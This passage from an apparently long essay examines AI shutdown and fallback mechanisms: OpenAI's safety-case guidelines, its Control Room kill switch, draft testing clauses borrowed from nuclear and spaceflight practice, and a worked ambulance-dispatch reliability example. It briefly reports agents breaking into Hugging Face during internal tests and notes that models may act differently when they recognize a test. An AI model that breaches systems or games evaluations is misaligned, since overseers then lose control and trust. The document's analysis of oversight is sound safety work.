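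California, New York and Illinois have passed legislation requiring AI developers to adopt frameworks for reducing risk. CPO Magazine reports that the Illinois bill also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety failures and requires a yearly third-party audit of security safeguards. An auditor might discover that nobody had tried the shutdown procedure, but only if they asked about it. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

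These state laws depend heavily on what developers put in their own frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, because it was unclear what they committed each company to do. The frameworks can also leave gaps in coverage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to both California's law and the EU Act, applies to models the company has released but covers internal use only in some cases, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in internal tests.

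### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed stricter rules for its own training runs. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, like those the UN's driving rules require for automated vehicles. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes the safety argument harder to complete rigorously.

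Safety cases usually concern whether a system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI's guidelines, however, apply only to an earlier stage, reinforcement learning, and not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The training team writes the safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. The company must also have a plan for immediately pausing every affected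 run if someone finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

The guidelines also include a new fallback that automatically pauses the training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. If nobody acknowledged the alert on 19 July, this pause could have shortened the delay of more than five hours before staff began stopping the tests. It would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. According to the published accounts, the guidelines call for repeated attacks on the sandbox to find gaps, but the accounts describe no comparable test of the automatic pause.

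OpenAI has since built a central stopping mechanism called Control Room. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that each job has an identifier, and that the computers running the model check with Control Room before producing more output. After a stop instruction, they reject further requests, even if the program sending them keeps running. A script that an agent had already started might continue for a while without the model.

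The 35 seconds covers only the last part of the response. If staff used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for raising an alert and another 30 for judging it, Control Room's delay would be about 1% of the total. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent results on how the mechanism performs or figures on how often it has stopped a job.

Control Room also stops all output if it breaks down itself. This is sensible for research, where an unnecessary pause mainly wastes time and money. It would be a poor default for a service people rely on, just as closing valves on loss of power was a poor default at Fukushima, where the reactor needed cooling.

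In November OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and was evaluating both models and safeguards before each new stage of development. Its leaders later proposed that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI suggested focusing on how well people can monitor a model. This would provide evidence about detection but not about the other four steps of a fallback. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the rule.

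In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the September guidelines might not be enough but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Such a body could decide what counts as proof that a fallback works.

### Seven draft clauses

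The draft clauses below adapt rules from other industries for a company that operates an AI system with a fallback. They are not quoted from any law or standard.

| Subject | Draft clause | Source sector |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and time limit | The operator states which events call for the fallback, how quickly it must reach the safe condition, and how long it must hold it. | Crewed spaceflight, hospital power |
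| Interdependent effects | The operator lists everything that the normal system and the fallback share, and shows what happens when each shared part fails. | Nuclear power |
| Data behind a simulation | The operator compares any simulation it relies on with measurements from the real system, across the stated range of demands. | Nuclear power |
| Full invocation | The operator invokes the complete fallback in the production configuration before relying on it. | Fire protection |
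| Repetition | The operator repeats the test at a stated interval and justifies the interval. | Process industry |
| Retesting | The operator states which changes cancel earlier results, and repeats the relevant tests after each one. | Space launch |
| Independent witness | Someone independent of the developer and the operator observes the full invocation and reports the result, including any failure. | Fire protection, space launch |

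**Demand and time limit.** No one can list every way an AI system can go wrong. The operator can partly avoid this problem by defining demands by effect rather than cause. For example, "no usable answer for 15 seconds" covers a crash, a network fault and a model that produces gibberish. Plausible but wrong answers need a separate measure, such as regular comparison with human decisions, and some will still go undetected.

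**Interdependent effects.** The nuclear rule *§ 53.440 Design requirements* (eCFR) also requires designers to consider common systems and the interfaces between them. AI operators may find this difficult because they rent much of their equipment and don't know what their suppliers share, so any list of shared parts will be incomplete. But engineers don't have to predict every interaction, because they can switch off each known service in a test copy of the system and see what else stops.

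**Data behind a simulation.** Nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do, and the next version may behave differently. This is a serious objection to simulating the model, but less so to simulating the fallback, which may consist of a timer, a switch and some people whose response times the operator can measure.

A full invocation test switches a live system to its fallback. If that is too dangerous at a quiet hour, with experienced staff ready to reverse it, the operator has little reason to expect the fallback to protect anyone in an emergency. Critics may still prefer to test a copy, because switching off a working system can hurt the people who depend on it. The argument for live testing fails for single-use fallbacks such as a launch escape, but most AI services can return to normal afterwards. Evaluation awareness also complicates the test when the fallback needs the model's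 cooperation, because the model may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

The people involved stay in practice through regular drills, but any drill can leave something in the wrong mode. The operator can run short automated tests often and full drills less often, and check after each one that the fallback is ready again.

The retesting clause would probably meet the most resistance, because developers may change a model, its instructions or its tools every week. A full drill after each change could delay an urgent security fix. How much to retest should therefore depend on what the change could affect. A new model might require another round of automated tests, while a new monitor or a change in permissions might require a full invocation. Urgent fixes could go live before the test, with a deadline for completing it. Zheng and colleagues, who recommended a contract for each component,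 similarly argue that these contracts should have versions and change along with the model and its training data. The operator could still misjudge what a change affects, so an occasional full drill would be necessary even if nothing important seemed to have changed.

**Independent witness.** Someone watching a drill needs much less access than someone auditing the model. A witness can time the response, check whether every copy has stopped and watch the replacement service begin. This limited role should ease any concerns companies have that outsiders would see trade secrets or lack the expertise to judge a complex model. The clause should also require witnesses to report failed drills, to prevent selective reporting.

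### An ambulance service that falls back on manual dispatch

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to decide which ambulance answers each call. If the system fails, dispatchers take over with a map, a list of vehicles and a radio. The service defines a demand as 15 seconds without a usable assignment. Dispatchers must take over within one minute and be able to continue for 12 hours. The service's numbers are invented, but the statistical results come from the same formula as for NASA's abort tests.

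To show with 90% confidence that the fallback works on at least 99% of demands, the service would need 230 consecutive successful invocations. At one drill a month, that would take about 19 years. If the service updates its model every three months and each update invalidates the earlier results, it will never have more than three valid successes. Three successes are enough to show, with 90% confidence, only that the fallback works at least 46% of the time.

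Not every update should cancel everything. A new model may fail in ways the monitor doesn't recognise, or record the ambulances' positions in a format the dispatchers' screens can't read. It won't change how well the radios work or how quickly a dispatcher can choose a vehicle. The service can therefore divide the work among several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | When | What it covers | What it can miss |
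|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection in a copy of the system | After every software update | Detection, the decision to switch, and transfer of calls to the dispatchers' screens | Faults nobody thought to inject |
| Exercises with recorded calls | Monthly | How quickly dispatchers work by hand | The pressure of real callers |
| Simulation | After changes to staffing or procedures | Storms, long outages and staff shortages | Anything the model leaves out |
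| Full switch to manual dispatch | Every three months, and after major changes | All five steps with the real equipment and staff | Busy periods and rare faults |

Fault injection can provide the largest share of the repeated tests. Suppose the service assigns 0.2 percentage points of its 1% failure allowance to the software and the other 0.8 to the people, radios and remaining equipment. Showing with 90% confidence that the software fails on no more than 1 demand in 500 requires 1,151 injected faults without a failure. At two minutes each, the tests take about 38 hours on one copy of the system, or less than 10 hours on four. The faults have to vary as real ones do, because injecting the same crash 1,151 times would reveal little about how the software handles other faults.

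Dividing the allowance makes the human part harder to prove by drills alone. Showing that it fails on no more than 0.8% of demands would take 287 successes, compared with the original 230. Also, if two claims each have 90% confidence, the confidence that both are true could be as low as 80%. The service therefore needs the simulation to cover most of the conditions that dispatchers might face.

Suppose the simulation assumes that each of six dispatchers needs three minutes per call, so they can handle 120 calls an hour. During a full switch on a quiet night, with 30 calls an hour, nobody waits and the drill succeeds. But recordings show that each call took four minutes, which lowers the team's capacity to 90 calls an hour. In a storm that brings 100 calls an hour, the queue would grow by 10 every hour. After six hours, 60 callers would be waiting, and the newest would wait another 40 minutes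 for a dispatcher. The drill was too quiet to produce this queue, but the call time measured during it was used to correct the simulation.

The service can also make a full switch safer by working up to it in stages. Dispatchers might first choose ambulances by hand while crews still receive the AI system's choices, then take over one district, and then the whole area. The AI system would keep running in the background so that a supervisor could switch back to it within seconds.

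That precaution could hide a common-cause failure. If the dispatchers' screens get the ambulances' positions from the same server as the AI system, the map will go blank when the server fails, and drills that leave the server running won't reveal this. At least one drill should therefore cut off the server, with printed maps ready and a neighbouring service on standby.

A fallback of this kind failed at London's ambulance service in November 1992. The dispatch computer locked up, the backup computer did not take over, and staff went back to paper. The official inquiry noted that the disruption was limited because this happened in the early hours, when there were few calls. The incident therefore showed only that paper dispatch worked when demand was low.

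If the service completes four full switches in a year without a failure, and no change invalidates the results, those drills show with 90% confidence that the fallback works at least 56% of the time. A claim that it works 99% of the time would still depend on the simulation and on the assumption that the injected faults resemble real ones. The service would also learn little from the drills about an AI system that kept sending ambulances promptly but chose slightly worse ones, adding two minutes to each journey. The 15-second timer would never trip, so dispatchers would not take over, however well they had performed in the drills.
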